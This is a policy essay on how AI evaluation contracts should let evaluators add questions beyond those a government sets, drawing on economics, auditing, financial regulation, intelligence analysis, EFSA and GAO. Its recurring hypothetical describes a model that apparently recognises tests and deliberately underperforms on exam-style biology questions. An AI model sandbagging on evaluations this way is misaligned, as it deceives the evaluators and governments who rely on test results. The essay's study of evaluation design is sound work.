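The best argument for adding questions is that evaluators learn things about a model that nobody knew when the commissioner wrote the task. They learn some of this by doing the set work properly. AISI recommends checks such as reading transcripts even when resources are limited. Someone who reads hundreds of transcripts to check a biology score will also see a lot that is unrelated to biology.

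But the commissioner also has relevant knowledge. AISI points out that state-backed evaluators can bring national security information into their work. For example, an official may know that a group has tried and failed to grow a certain organism, and may have written a seemingly dull question for that reason. Because the contractor knows more about the model and the government knows more about the threat, neither can judge alone whether an unexpected result matters, and secrecy sometimes prevents them from discussing it.

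*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision, which tends to go to whoever has the information. In its model, a principal (here the commissioner) and an agent (the evaluator) each look for a worthwhile project, and each has some chance of finding one. If the principal succeeds, it picks the project it prefers. If only the agent succeeds, the principal approves whatever the agent proposes, as long as their interests aren't badly opposed, because the alternative is to do nothing.

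The agent's choice is therefore adopted with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, even though the principal keeps its veto. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the commissioner has a 20% chance of working out for itself which question matters most, and the evaluator has a 60% chance. The commissioner's choice is then adopted 20% of the time and the evaluator's 48% of the time. In the remaining 32% of cases, neither knows enough to choose.

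This weakens the objection about unelected contractors. A contractor that can't add questions can still strongly influence what the government asks, through workshops and briefings. Banning added questions doesn't remove that influence and may only make it harder for outsiders to see, because a question that began with the contractor appears in the contract as the government's.

The model also predicts that the evaluator will search less the more often the commissioner overrides it, because its effort matters only when the commissioner hasn't already made up its mind. A commissioner that rejects every proposal should expect the evaluator to stop making them. Giving the evaluator formal authority encourages it to search harder, but the commissioner then has to accept choices it dislikes. This is worthwhile when the two want much the same thing. A nonprofit and a government that both worry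 about engineered pandemics probably have similar enough goals, but a company hoping to sell a follow-up study may want something different.

### When risks move faster than contracts

The EU's contracts on weapons risks run for three years. Scale AI argues that the United States should be able to evaluate a newly released Chinese model within days. If that is roughly the right speed, a list of questions that a government fixes in the first year of a contract will be out of date long before the last year. The evaluator works throughout the contract and can change what it examines sooner than a ministry can rewrite the task, especially as procurement law limits how far the parties can enlarge a contract.

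A commissioner can get much of this flexibility while keeping control of the questions, either by ordering evaluations on demand, as the AI Office does, or by reviewing the list every few months. Rapid change is also a reason to keep some questions fixed, because measuring how fast the models are improving requires an unchanging test. The speed of change is therefore a fairly good reason to let someone add questions quickly, but it doesn't follow that this has to be the evaluator.

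### A clean result on a narrow question

Suppose the evaluator in the biology case had noticed nothing odd and reported that the model gave novices no measurable uplift on the tasks tested. A minister might summarise this as "tests found no biological risk". That summary would seem to cover experts, other kinds of biology and the removal of safeguards, none of which the evaluator studied. If the model later helps a trained biologist to do something terrible, people will remember the evaluation as having cleared it.

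The usual answer is to write a good scope statement. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring and acknowledge what they exclude, partly because this limits the claims that anyone can make from the results. A sentence such as "we did not test whether people with laboratory training gain from the model" takes little effort to write and needs no extra access.

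A scope statement can show that a gap exists, but not whether the gap contains a danger. Caveats also tend to get lost when people summarise summaries. But adding questions is a poor way to stop readers from concluding more than the evaluation supports. A broader evaluation still leaves topics out, and because it looks thorough, readers may be less likely to ask what is missing. The evaluator needs a good scope statement however many questions it asks. If it adds its own questions, it should do so because it thinks they may reveal a problem.

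### Finite effort, and where it goes

Time spent on questions the evaluator adds is taken from the set questions, unless someone pays for more days. People who evaluate humanitarian aid have long complained about spreading the work too thin. ALNAP's *Can funding constraints push us toward better, more focused evaluation?* describes how too many questions harm the quality and use of evaluations and limit what anyone learns from them. The article attributes this overload to the rigid application of standard criteria rather than to questions added by evaluators. Commissioners can overload an evaluation themselves, so an evaluator might start by proposing to delete a few set questions.

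How an evaluator divides its time will depend partly on what it is paid for. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied workers whose tasks compete for their attention when the employer can measure the results of only some. If the employer pays a bonus for a measured task, workers give up potential earnings when they spend time on the others, so they shift effort to the measured task even if the employer values the others just as highly. In the standard example, teachers who are paid by test scores spend more time preparing pupils for the test and less on whatever it leaves out.

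This explains why an employer may do best by paying a fixed wage even when it has a good, objective measure of one task and its workers respond strongly to bonuses. In the model, workers put in some effort without a bonus, so a fixed wage doesn't make them idle. It also removes their reason to favour one task over the others.

If a contract pays for each completed answer to a set question and merely permits the evaluator to ask its own, the evaluator will probably ask few of its own, because doing so would mean giving up paid work. The contract should therefore set aside paid hours for these questions, as some public bodies do to protect free research. It shouldn't pay a bonus for each unexpected finding, because that would encourage the evaluator to inflate the number it reports.

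Automated testing can produce a similar drift even without a bonus. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that deciding to automate creates pressure to measure whatever a machine can easily score. A suspicion that the model recognises tests is hard to turn into questions that a machine can score, so a heavily automated programme would be likely to neglect it.

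Another remedy is to split the work. Balmaceda's *Job Design and Incentives* (2011) analyses firms that narrow jobs so that workers have fewer poorly rewarded tasks to neglect. A government could similarly hire one contractor to run the fixed tests and another to look for surprises. But in the biology case the surprise came from the fixed tests, so the second contractor would need to see the first one's transcripts. In Balmaceda's model, firms have less reason to narrow jobs when moral standards motivate workers. This is somewhat encouraging, since many people who test models for dangerous abilities took the job because the dangers worry them.

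### A worked example with 100 days

A simple model can show how many days might be worth holding back. All the numbers in it are invented. An evaluator has 100 days of work. There is one decisive fact to find, meaning a fact that would change the commissioner's decision, and *q* is the probability that it lies outside the set questions. The evaluator spends *r* days on its own questions and the remaining 100 − *r* on the set ones. Its chance of finding the fact is:

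(1 − *q*)(1 − e^(−(100 − *r*)/30)) + *q*(1 − e^(−*r*/20))

The first half of the formula covers a fact that lies within the set questions. The chance of finding it rises quickly at first and then levels off, reaching 63% after 30 days, 86% after 60 and 96% after 100. The second half does the same for a fact outside the set questions, but the chance reaches 63% after only 20 days, assuming the evaluator is following up a suspicion.

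Suppose that *q* is 0.10. If the evaluator spends all its time on the set questions, it has an 86.8% chance of finding the decisive fact. The best choice is to hold back about 18.5 days for other questions, which raises the chance to 90.1%. Doing so lowers the chance of finding a fact that lies within the set questions only from 96% to 93%, while the chance of finding one outside them rises from zero to 60%.

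| Probability that the fact lies outside the set questions (*q*) | Best number of days to hold back (*r*) | Chance of finding it with no days held back | Chance with the best *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| 0.05 | 9.5 | 0.916 | 0.922 |
| 0.10 | 18.5 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| 0.20 | 28.2 | 0.771 | 0.878 |

If *q* is below about 0.023, the evaluator should not hold any time in reserve. Above that, a modest reserve gets most of the possible gain. With *q* at 0.10, for example, a ten-day reserve would get about four-fifths of it.

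The size of the contract matters as much as *q*. With *q* still at 0.10, an evaluator with only 40 days should spend all of them on the set questions, because each day spent on them still adds a lot of value. With 200 days, it should keep about 58, or 29% of its time, for its own questions. A rule that every evaluator should reserve a tenth of its budget would therefore be wrong for most contracts. Devpolicy Blog's *Use it or produce it* (2026) reports a similar view about aid from Dean Karlan, former chief economist of the American aid agency USAID. He argues that donors shouldn't set evaluation budgets as a share of a programme's cost. They should spend more where the evidence could influence a lot of future spending and little is already known, and less where politics has already settled the matter. By analogy, AI evaluators should reserve more time for their own questions when the model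 is of a new kind than when it is the fifth routine update of an old one.

The value of *q* has to be estimated, and an evaluator that enjoys its own questions will tend to guess high, while a commissioner that wrote the list will tend to guess low. The formula also fixes *r* at the start, but a real evaluator learns as it works. Before the biology evaluation began, 0.05 might have been a reasonable guess. Almost anyone would have raised that guess after seeing the model fail exam questions that it answered correctly for volunteers. This favours leaving some days unassigned until the first results arrive, and running a light test, as INESIA advises, before committing the rest.

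The model includes a benefit for finding a real fact but no penalty for reporting a false one. If the evaluator runs 20 independent extra comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one. The commissioner may then restrict a harmless AI model or waste weeks checking the result. The evaluator can reduce this risk by writing down its extra question before it looks at the data and by repeating any surprising result on fresh prompts, but both take time out of *r*.

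A legal challenge could also do far more damage than the loss of the days involved. Adding questions gains only 3.3 percentage points at *q* = 0.10, so if it brought even a 4% risk that a developer would get the whole evaluation thrown out, the evaluator would do better to add none. The risk is probably much lower than that when the commissioner has approved the addition or the evaluator only rereads its own transcripts, and higher when the evaluator has used special access for an undeclared purpose.

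Finally, the commissioner may lose trust in the evaluator. A government that paid for 100 days on novices and learns afterwards that it got about 80 may hire someone else next time. It may also stop explaining the reasons behind its questions, making it harder for the evaluator to judge which surprises matter. Most of that damage comes from the commissioner finding out afterwards, so an evaluator that wants to set days aside for other questions should agree this with the commissioner before the work starts.

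## Fields in which the customer sets the question

Accountants, financial regulators and intelligence agencies have had to decide what an expert may do when someone else writes the question. Forensic laboratories and factory auditors also take questions from customers, and some have failed in well-known cases. The written rules of these fields are much more detailed than anything public about AI contracts, but they show only what a profession expects of its members, not how often members comply.

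Accountants sell two different services. In agreed-upon procedures, they carry out a list of checks and report the results without giving an opinion. In an assurance engagement, they decide for themselves what evidence they need and give a conclusion. The other two practices are "skilled person" reviews, in which a British financial regulator orders an expert report on a firm, and the analysis that American intelligence agencies write for government officials.

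| | Agreed-upon procedures | Assurance | Skilled person review | US intelligence analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the question? | Client and accountant agree on each check | Client picks the subject, accountant picks the tests | Regulator | Officials, through lists of requirements |
| Can the expert refuse or amend it? | Must refuse unsuitable checks; changes need the client's consent | Must refuse limits that would rule out a conclusion | Can discuss it, but the regulator decides | No stated right to refuse |
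| Who pays? | Usually the client | Usually the client | The firm under review | The government |
| What happens to out-of-scope findings? | Mostly left to the accountant's judgement | Accountant must consider whom to tell | Expert must tell the regulator about possible serious breaches | Analyst should report whatever would be useful |
| Who sees the report? | The client and other intended users | The intended users | The regulator and usually the firm | Officials with access |

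### Agreed-upon procedures and assurance

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards that accountants use in many countries. Under its *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020), the accountant and the client agree on the checks, and the accountant reports the results as facts from which readers draw their own conclusions. Each check must be specific enough that another accountant would get an equivalent result. "Compare the contract with the record of bids" would be specific enough, but "review costs to see if they are reasonable" would not, because people disagree about what is reasonable. The IAASB says that regulators, funding bodies and creditors use these reports.

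In one of the standard's model reports, a regulator wants help deciding whether purchases followed its procurement rules. The accountant gets a list of the year's 125 contracts from the managers of the organisation under review and finds 37 worth more than $25,000. The accountant checks whether each of these received bids from at least three contractors on an approved list, and whether the final payment was within $100 of the agreed price. All 37 contracts meet both conditions.

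In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, this finding means only that 37 contracts passed two checks. The accountant hasn't examined the 88 smaller contracts or looked for any that the managers left off the list. The checks would not have caught a manager who split a $60,000 purchase into three $20,000 contracts, or three contractors who secretly fixed their bids.

Suppose the regulator had instead asked for assurance that the purchases followed the rules. The accountant would have had to think about how someone might break them, and splitting contracts is an obvious way. They would probably have sampled the smaller contracts and compared the managers' list with payment records. Even if the 37 contracts looked the same in both reports, the regulator would know from a clean conclusion that a professional had looked for the likely problems and found nothing serious enough to change the answer.

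*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of an international standard, defines two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the accountant does enough work to state that the information is right in all material respects. Limited assurance requires less work, and the accountant states only that they have found nothing to suggest a material error. The report must then warn readers that this level of assurance is substantially lower.

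An assurance engagement also differs in how the accountant treats managers' explanations. In the IAASB's second model report, 26 of the 37 payments don't match the contract price, and the managers blame a 1% rise in sales tax. A $65,000 contract had no competing bids, which the managers attribute to an emergency. The accountant reports both explanations without vouching for them. In an assurance engagement, the accountant would have to judge whether such explanations were reasonable and consistent with the other evidence.

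#### Refusing, amending and digging further

An accountant who carries out agreed-upon procedures has little freedom once the work begins. Before accepting, they must find out what the client wants the report for, and must turn the job down if they know of anything that makes the checks inappropriate for that purpose. The IAASB gives the example of checks selected to bias readers' decisions. Another warning sign is that an assurance engagement might serve the client better, in which case the accountant can suggest one. The duty to turn down inappropriate checks applies even though the final report disclaims any view on whether the checks were appropriate.

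If something unexpected turns up partway through, the accountant can propose different checks but must agree the amended terms with the client. The standard treats this as fairly ordinary. In some engagements, the two sides keep revising the checks as they get new information.

In an assurance engagement, the client has much less power to narrow the work. If the client's limits would prevent the accountant from reaching a conclusion, the accountant must not accept the job as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. A client who wants to change the terms later needs a reasonable justification, and the accountant can't disregard evidence obtained before the change.

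The accountant also has to follow up unexpected findings that affect the conclusion. In a limited assurance engagement, an accountant who has reason to suspect a material error must keep gathering evidence until they can tell whether one is likely. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the accountant must reassess the risks and change the planned tests when new evidence contradicts the old. In both kinds of engagement, if two sources of evidence conflict, the accountant has to work out what further testing would resolve it. When the necessary evidence isn't available, the Malaysian Institute of Accountants says the accountant can qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw if the law allows it.

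These duties apply to evidence that bears on the conclusion. If the accountant notices something else, such as unsafe machinery during a check on emissions figures, they must consider whether to tell the client, the organisation's leaders or others, but need not investigate it. In agreed-upon procedures, signs of fraud, lawbreaking or misleading information also call for a response, which the IAASB leaves to professional judgement. Laws and ethical codes may require the accountant to tell an authority, or a duty of confidentiality may prevent it.

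Reports on agreed-upon procedures always warn that further checks might have revealed other matters. Where local law permits, the accountant can also restrict who receives or uses the report if outsiders might misunderstand it or it contains confidential information.

The two services also differ on independence. The international ethics code requires accountants who carry out agreed-upon procedures to be objective. It doesn't require them to be independent, though national rules or the contract may. The accountant's report must disclose which rules applied. An accountant who gives assurance must be independent, presumably because the reader is relying on the accountant's judgement.

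### Skilled person reviews of financial firms

Section 166 of the UK's *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* lets a regulator obtain an expert report on a firm. The regulator can appoint the expert itself, or it can order the firm to provide a report by an expert the regulator has nominated or approved. In the Act's text as of 2018, the firm and anyone who provides it with relevant services must give the expert whatever help the expert reasonably requires. A court can enforce this duty.

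The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms behave, and its *SUP 5 Reports by skilled persons* explains how it sets the scope of an expert's report on a firm. The FCA sends the firm a written notice of the report's purpose, scope, timetable and required contents. It can ask about anything it reasonably needs for its work as a regulator. It normally discusses the scope and likely cost with the firm before it decides, and sees value in including the expert in discussions around the time of the notice. An expert who thinks the FCA is asking the wrong question can therefore object early. Nothing in these rules lets the expert change the scope alone, although the FCA is willing to talk during the work.

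In 2025/26, the FCA ordered 31 reviews. The firm under review appointed the expert in 26 of them, and the FCA in the other five. Financial crime was the most common subject, with 12 reviews, while technology and information management had only one. Eleven companies carried out all 31 reviews. The total excludes the separate figures for the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers.

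The firm always pays for the review. The 19 reviews completed that year cost £47.6 million, an average of £2.5 million each. Costs varied widely. The FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026) gives a total of only £624,783.64 for three insurance reviews, so the other 16 must have averaged about £2.9 million.

This arrangement saves the regulator money but gives the firm a reason to argue for a narrower review. When it considers cost, the FCA takes into account whether the firm might learn something useful or should have done the work anyway. The expert may also hope for more business from the firm or its competitors. Before approving an expert, the FCA considers whether they are detached enough, for example when they would be judging a system they helped to build. It may still accept the firm's own auditor where that saves money.

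#### Serious matters outside the scope

The regulator controls the question tightly, but the expert must also report some things the regulator didn't ask about. Under FCA rules, when a firm appoints the expert, the contract must "require and permit" the expert to tell the FCA about a possible breach of the firm's regulatory requirements that might affect whether the FCA acts. This duty covers any such breach that the expert learns of while working on the review and reasonably believes may have happened, and it continues after the appointment ends.

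The word "permit" matters as much as "require", because without it the firm could argue that the expert had broken a promise of confidentiality by reporting the problem. The clause doesn't require the expert to search for breaches. This part of the rule also covers only breaches, so an expert who found a lawful but reckless business practice would have to rely on another rule or an informal conversation to raise it.

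If the firm appoints the expert, the expert usually reports through the firm, which can normally comment in writing before the report reaches the FCA. This lets the firm correct factual mistakes, but it also gives the firm a chance to press for softer wording. An expert appointed by the FCA reports to it directly.

### Intelligence requirements and analytic standards

In the United States, the president and other senior officials tell the intelligence agencies what they need to know, and the agencies turn these needs into prioritized requirements. The requirements influence what the agencies collect, such as which places satellites photograph, and what their analysts study. The agencies' budgets cover this work, so officials don't pay for each answer. The agencies provide information for policy decisions but don't recommend policies.

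The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees these agencies, sets rules for their analysts in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The directive calls the people who receive intelligence "customers". It requires analysts to keep track of customers' activities, schedules and current requirements so that their work arrives in time to be useful.

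The directive does not explicitly give analysts the right to open their own inquiries, a right some watchdogs have, but several of its requirements can take them well beyond the original question. A report should present "all judgments that would be useful to customers", including difficult ones that the analyst might get wrong. It should consider other plausible explanations, particularly when an unlikely event could have severe consequences. Analysts should also identify critical gaps in the information and work with the people who collect it to fill them.

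For example, an official might ask whether a country is about to test a missile, and an analyst studying photographs of the launch site might see signs of a serious fuel leak. The official didn't ask about safety but would probably want to know, so the analyst should mention it. Raising a matter like this is much easier than investigating it, because finding out how bad the leak is may require new photographs, and the analyst would have to persuade colleagues to take them at the expense of something else.

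The directive sets strict rules for the independence of analysts' answers. ODNI forbids analysts to slant an assessment to suit anyone's agenda or to let a policy preference influence their judgement. Analysts shouldn't be unduly constrained by earlier judgements when new developments call for a change, and they should explain in the report how its main judgements differ from previous ones.

#### How close an analyst should be to the customer

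People who favour closeness between analysts and officials point out that officials often ask for something other than what they need. An official who asks how many troops are on a border may be deciding whether to evacuate an embassy. An analyst who knows this can discuss roads and airports as well as troops. Otherwise, the analyst may give an accurate answer that doesn't help with the decision, or send useful information too late. Officials may also stop reading analysts who seem to know nothing about their problems.

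The case for distance is that analysts who work closely with an official soon learn which answers that official hopes for. They may then soften an unwelcome judgement, or demand more proof for it than for a welcome one, without meaning to mislead anyone. Repeated questions can also distort the picture even when every answer is honest. If an official asks twenty times about a country's weapons and never about its failing economy, the agencies may write a great deal about the weapons and hardly notice the economy.

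ODNI asks analysts to stay close to customers on needs and timing but independent in judgement. This seems sensible, but a ban on slanted answers does little about slanted questions. The duty to offer useful judgements helps somewhat, provided that analysts have time to think about matters that aren't on the list.

Analysts who think someone is distorting their work can go to an ombuds, an official who hears complaints confidentially. The ODNI ombuds can counsel them, arbitrate, make recommendations and start inquiries. Analysts at other agencies must normally try their own agency's procedures first, but can go straight to the ombuds if they believe those procedures won't keep the complaint confidential. The ombuds reports to a senior ODNI official and must hold no other job there. The directive doesn't mention any power to overrule the managers who approve a report. The post's existence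 suggests that ODNI expects some pressure on analysts and doesn't rely on the written rule alone to resist it.

American intelligence agencies also need outside help. According to an account published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the director of national intelligence acknowledged in a directive that the agencies would seldom have enough expertise to give all the detailed answers their customers demanded, and told them to draw on academics, businesses and think tanks. An AI evaluator working for a government could be in much the same position as those outsiders.

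### What an AI evaluator could take from each practice

A fixed set of exam questions with a fixed marking scheme resembles agreed-upon procedures. The commissioner chooses the questions, the evaluator runs them, and the score is supposed to be reproducible by someone else. The score is less firm than a count of contracts because it can depend on the wording of the prompts. In the biology case, an evaluator following the accountants' rules couldn't agree to run only the exam if it already knew that the model held back in anything resembling an exam. It would have to explain the problem and propose a better test. If it discovered the problem partway through, it would ask the commissioner to amend the task.

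Evaluators could also easily copy the accountants' care with words. The IAASB warns against terms such as "significant", which people interpret in different ways. In an uplift study, "no significant uplift" might mean that the difference was too small to matter, or that the study had too few volunteers to detect a difference. The evaluator should give the measured difference and the uncertainty around it.

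An evaluator that tells a government whether a model helps novices is giving a conclusion, so its work is closer to assurance. If the model answered exam questions poorly but gave volunteers good answers, the evaluator would then have conflicting evidence. It would have to investigate the conflict as part of the set question, and would not need a reserved share to do so. It would not have to find out whether the model also holds back in hacking tests, unless that affected its conclusion about biology. If the developer refused the access needed to resolve the conflict, the evaluator would have to qualify its conclusion or give none.

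Few AI evaluators could accurately call their work assurance, though. The accounting standard requires suitable criteria and a reasonable expectation of getting enough evidence, while AISI considers the science too young to certify that a system is safe. The standard's detailed rules also mainly cover checks on someone else's measurements, whereas AI evaluators usually make their own. Evaluators can still adopt the rule about conflicting evidence without calling their work assurance. A commissioner shouldn't choose a few narrow tests, as in agreed-upon procedures, and then present the result as though the evaluator had decided what evidence was sufficient.

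Skilled person reviews are the closest match to the EU's rules, since in both the regulator sets the purpose, may appoint the expert and can compel the company to cooperate. Bringing the expert into discussions before the wording is final would cost the AI Office very little. The financial model, in which the company pays, is harder to copy. The average skilled person review costs more than the €1.8 million that the AI Office has set aside for its entire lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The 19 completed reviews together cost several times CAISI's annual budget of $10 million. Making developers pay could therefore fund much deeper evaluations, but it would bring back part of the conflict of interest that government payment removes.

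The duty to report serious breaches would also need some adjustment for AI. Finance is heavily regulated, so many dangerous practices are also breaches. But an AI model may be dangerous even if its developer has broken no rule, especially in the United States, where federal testing is voluntary. The mismatch in the biology case might suggest that the developer's own risk assessment was inadequate, which could be a breach in the EU, but an evaluator might reasonably doubt it. An AI version of the clause should therefore cover evidence of serious danger as well as suspected breaches, and should override any confidentiality agreement with the developer that would block the report.

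Evaluators could borrow a method from intelligence analysis to report a suspicion they haven't had time to test. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) assigns probability ranges to its terms for likelihood, so that "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. It keeps the likelihood of an event separate from the analyst's confidence in the evidence for that judgement. An evaluator could write that the model is likely to be deliberately underperforming on tests, and explain separately that this judgement rests on a small number of transcripts. The commissioner could then decide whether to pay for a proper investigation.

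The analogy is weakest on job security. An intelligence analyst who annoys an official will often still have a job the next year, but a contractor may not get another contract. Contractors also need a developer's cooperation to gather new evidence, whereas intelligence agencies rarely ask permission from the governments they study. An evaluator should therefore be careful about how closely it works with the commissioner. Close contact is most useful while they plan the tests, because the evaluator can learn what decision depends on the answer. It is riskier once the results are in, when the commissioner may know which result it prefers. At that stage, a contractor would benefit from someone like the ombuds, preferably outside the office that decides whether to rehire it.

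## Fields in which evaluators may add questions

Some public bodies work mostly on questions that others have set but may also open inquiries of their own. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) advises the EU on risks in food, and the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal spending and programmes for Congress. The US national laboratories do research for the government and set aside part of their budgets for ideas from their own scientists. These institutions are permanent, so they are imperfect models for a contractor hired for three years, but they show what governments have wanted in return for letting experts choose some of the questions.

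### How EFSA agrees its questions with the Commission

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses whether things like additives and pesticide residues are dangerous, and the Commission and member states decide what to do about them. Under Article 29 of its founding law, Regulation 178/2002 (EUR-Lex text as of January 2026), EFSA must give a scientific opinion when the Commission asks for one or when other EU legislation requires it. The European Parliament and member states can also ask for opinions. EFSA also issues opinions "on its own initiative" on matters within its mission.

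A request must explain the scientific issue and why it matters to the EU. According to EFSA's *Working practices*, an older guide to its procedures, EFSA then discusses the request with the Commission to clear up any questions, such as whether the deadline is feasible. The two agree on a mandate, which sets the final terms of the work.

EFSA can refuse or propose changes to a request that is unclear, lacks the required background or overlaps with another request on the same issue. It can also decline to repeat an earlier opinion if there is no new science to consider. It must give reasons for any refusal. None of these grounds covers a clear question that EFSA thinks is less important than another, so it has to answer that question and pursue the other one separately.

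In the biology case, an evaluator with these rights could object that the question "Does the model help novices?" is unclear, because the model may behave differently during tests. The evaluator could propose asking whether the model helps novices in ordinary use, and whether exam-style tests accurately predict this.

According to EUR-Lex, EFSA must also publish any requests it has refused or modified, along with the reasons. Outsiders could therefore find out if EFSA persuaded the Commission to widen a question. But if the Commission rejected the proposal, EFSA might answer the original question and have no refusal or modification to publish, so outsiders would not learn of the proposal through this rule.

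Under the regulation, only the Commission can ask EFSA to commission studies that verify the evidence behind an assessment, and only in exceptional cases of serious controversy or contradictory results. These studies may have a wider scope than the evidence they check, which is sensible because the explanation for a contradiction often lies outside the original study, as it probably does in the biology case.

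### Self-tasks

EFSA calls an inquiry it starts itself a self-task. Its glossary entry *self-task* describes how EFSA identifies an issue that deserves more attention "during the course of its regular work". EFSA uses self-tasks to look into emerging problems, gather evidence and write new guidance. The evaluator's suspicion in the biology case arose in much the same way, from running the tests the commissioner had ordered.

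Article 29 doesn't require the Commission's permission for a self-task. The Commission has more influence earlier, when EFSA plans its year. EFSA's executive director consults the Commission and drafts a work programme, which the management board adopts. The programme must be consistent with the EU's legislative and policy priorities on food safety.

The Commission can't dictate the result, because it appoints only two of the board's 35 voting members. Each of the 27 member states has a seat, the European Parliament appoints two members, and four more represent consumers, environmental groups, farmers and industry. Commission officials may attend meetings of EFSA's scientific panels, but the regulation forbids them to try to influence the discussion.

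EFSA seems to write terms of reference even for work it assigns itself. In a March 2021 mandate, EFSA (2021) set out the tasks of its standing working group on emerging risks, after its Scientific Committee had confirmed that the group's old terms needed updating. An AI evaluator could easily do the same for questions it adds on its own initiative. Writing down the question, its purpose and an end point before starting will make it harder to drift from one interesting result to the next.

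The regulation sets no minimum or maximum share for self-tasks, but the experts' time probably limits them in practice. Each scientific panel has at most 21 members, who handle requests as well as self-tasks, and EFSA must normally meet the deadline in a request. A self-task with no outside deadline is easy to postpone, so EFSA may never answer some of the questions it has the right to ask.

When EFSA has information that suggests a serious emerging risk, it must ask member states, the Commission and other EU agencies for more, and they must reply urgently. The duty to reply doesn't extend to companies, but it still gives EFSA more help than an AI contractor has. The closest equivalent under the AI Act is the scientific panel's right to issue alerts, which contractors don't share.

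### How GAO turns a request into questions

GAO's head, the Comptroller General, has broad legal authority. U.S. Code's *Investigating the use of public money* (2023) requires the Comptroller General to investigate "all matters related to the receipt, disbursement, and use of public money". A 1970 law added the power to evaluate the results of government programmes, at Congress's request or on the Comptroller General's own initiative.

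Most of GAO's work still starts in Congress. Some laws and committee reports require GAO to study a subject, and members of Congress can also request studies, often with a particular answer in mind. GAO (2014) explained that once it accepts a request, its teams develop "nonpartisan, objective researchable questions" on the subject.

For example, a senator who dislikes a federal training scheme might ask GAO to expose how wasteful it is. GAO could instead ask how much the scheme cost, how many trainees found work, and whether officials checked the training companies' invoices. The senator would still learn whether the scheme was wasteful, but so would a colleague who had voted for it. (The example is invented.)

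GAO's *Congressional Protocols*, agreed in consultation with Congress and last updated in 2017, lay out the steps:

1. A member of Congress writes to the Comptroller General, ideally after talking to GAO staff about what to ask.
2. GAO considers whether it has the legal authority, access and staff to do the work, and whether anyone else is already investigating. It generally accepts or declines within 10 business days. If it declines, it explains why and, where appropriate, suggests an alternative.
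3. Generally within 20 business days of starting the work, GAO meets the member's staff to learn what information they need and to discuss the research questions.
4. GAO designs the study and then confirms in a letter what the two sides have agreed.
5. During the work, GAO briefs the requester and reports any significant change that affects the scope, such as unreliable data.

GAO sends the letter only after it has designed the study. By then it knows what data exist and which questions it can answer, so it is less likely to promise something impossible. In public procurement, however, the government usually describes the task before it has chosen the evaluator. The EU's workshops with its contractors partly make up for this, though they take place after the parties have signed.

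According to GAO (2025), Congress does not prescribe GAO's approach or conclusions. A GAO-style evaluator, like an accountant giving assurance, could therefore check for test recognition as part of answering the question about novices.

### The small share GAO chooses itself

GAO's protocols put legal mandates first, then requests from congressional and committee leaders, then those from individual members. They also reserve "a limited portion" of GAO's resources for work that the Comptroller General initiates. This work is supposed to address significant current or emerging issues, or matters of broad interest to Congress, with an emphasis on problems that are long-range or span several subjects. Individual requesters are likely to neglect these problems because each tends to ask about a particular programme.

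The protocols don't specify how large the limited portion is. Brown (2026), then acting Comptroller General, told a Senate subcommittee in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* that requests and mandates "consistently account for 95 percent or more" of GAO's resources, which leaves at most 5% for work of its own choosing. GAO had about $903 million for fiscal year 2026, so that work could have cost up to $45 million, more than four times CAISI's annual budget.

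GAO spends such a small share of its time on its own ideas because Congress asks for so much work. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* counts 538 requests in a single year. If GAO spent a third of its time on its own ideas, it would have to turn down many more requests from Congress, which also decides its budget.

The Comptroller General's authority also helps when a requester withdraws support for a study. Members of Congress can do this at any time before GAO issues the report, and might be tempted to if the findings embarrass them. GAO can still finish the study if it has already spent significant resources on it or if publication is in the public interest, and it then treats the report as one the Comptroller General started. An AI contractor generally has no such option when its government client cancels an embarrassing evaluation.

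Requesters can delay the public release of a finished GAO report by only up to 30 days, or longer in limited cases, and reports that fulfil a legal mandate become public immediately. GAO will also disclose the source, scope and methods of most work in progress to anyone who asks, though not for classified work or investigations. For AI evaluations on dangerous biology, a government might accept a similar rule that made the questions public but kept the answers secret, though some questions would still reveal what the government was worried about.

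Legal authority doesn't protect GAO's budget. In June 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Deep Cuts to GAO Proposed in House Legislative Spending Measure* (2025) reported that House Republicans wanted to cut its funding by about half, to $415.4 million. Congress didn't make this cut, and Brown reported a flat appropriation of $811.9 million for 2026. According to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Legislative Branch Summary*, a House bill for 2027 would cut funding to $612 million and is expected to cause over 1,000 layoffs. If GAO had to shrink, it would probably first cut the work that nobody in Congress had requested.

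### Lord Rothschild's customers and contractors

Britain tried a similar division of labour in government research. In 1971 Lord Rothschild, who had run research at Shell and then led the cabinet's think tank, proposed that government departments buy applied research as customers. A department would say what it wanted, a contractor would do the work if it could, and the department would pay. Hansard's *Government Research and Development* records a debate in which Lord Sandford spoke about a department's three roles as a generator, customer and user of research.

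Rothschild wanted customers to control only some research. He left basic research to the scientists and proposed that departments pay a surcharge, averaging about 10%, on the applied research they ordered. Laboratories could spend that money on research that no customer had requested. They needed such research to keep up with their subjects and train staff. If customers paid only for immediate answers, eventually nobody would be able to provide them.

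If the AI Office added a 10% surcharge to a €1.8 million contract, the evaluator would have €180,000 for its own questions and still have the full €1.8 million for the set ones. Reserving 10% of the original €1.8 million would instead take time for the evaluator's own questions from the set work. The worked example with 100 days assumed a fixed budget, so own-initiative questions reduced the time for set work. With a surcharge, the commissioner would pay for that extra time.

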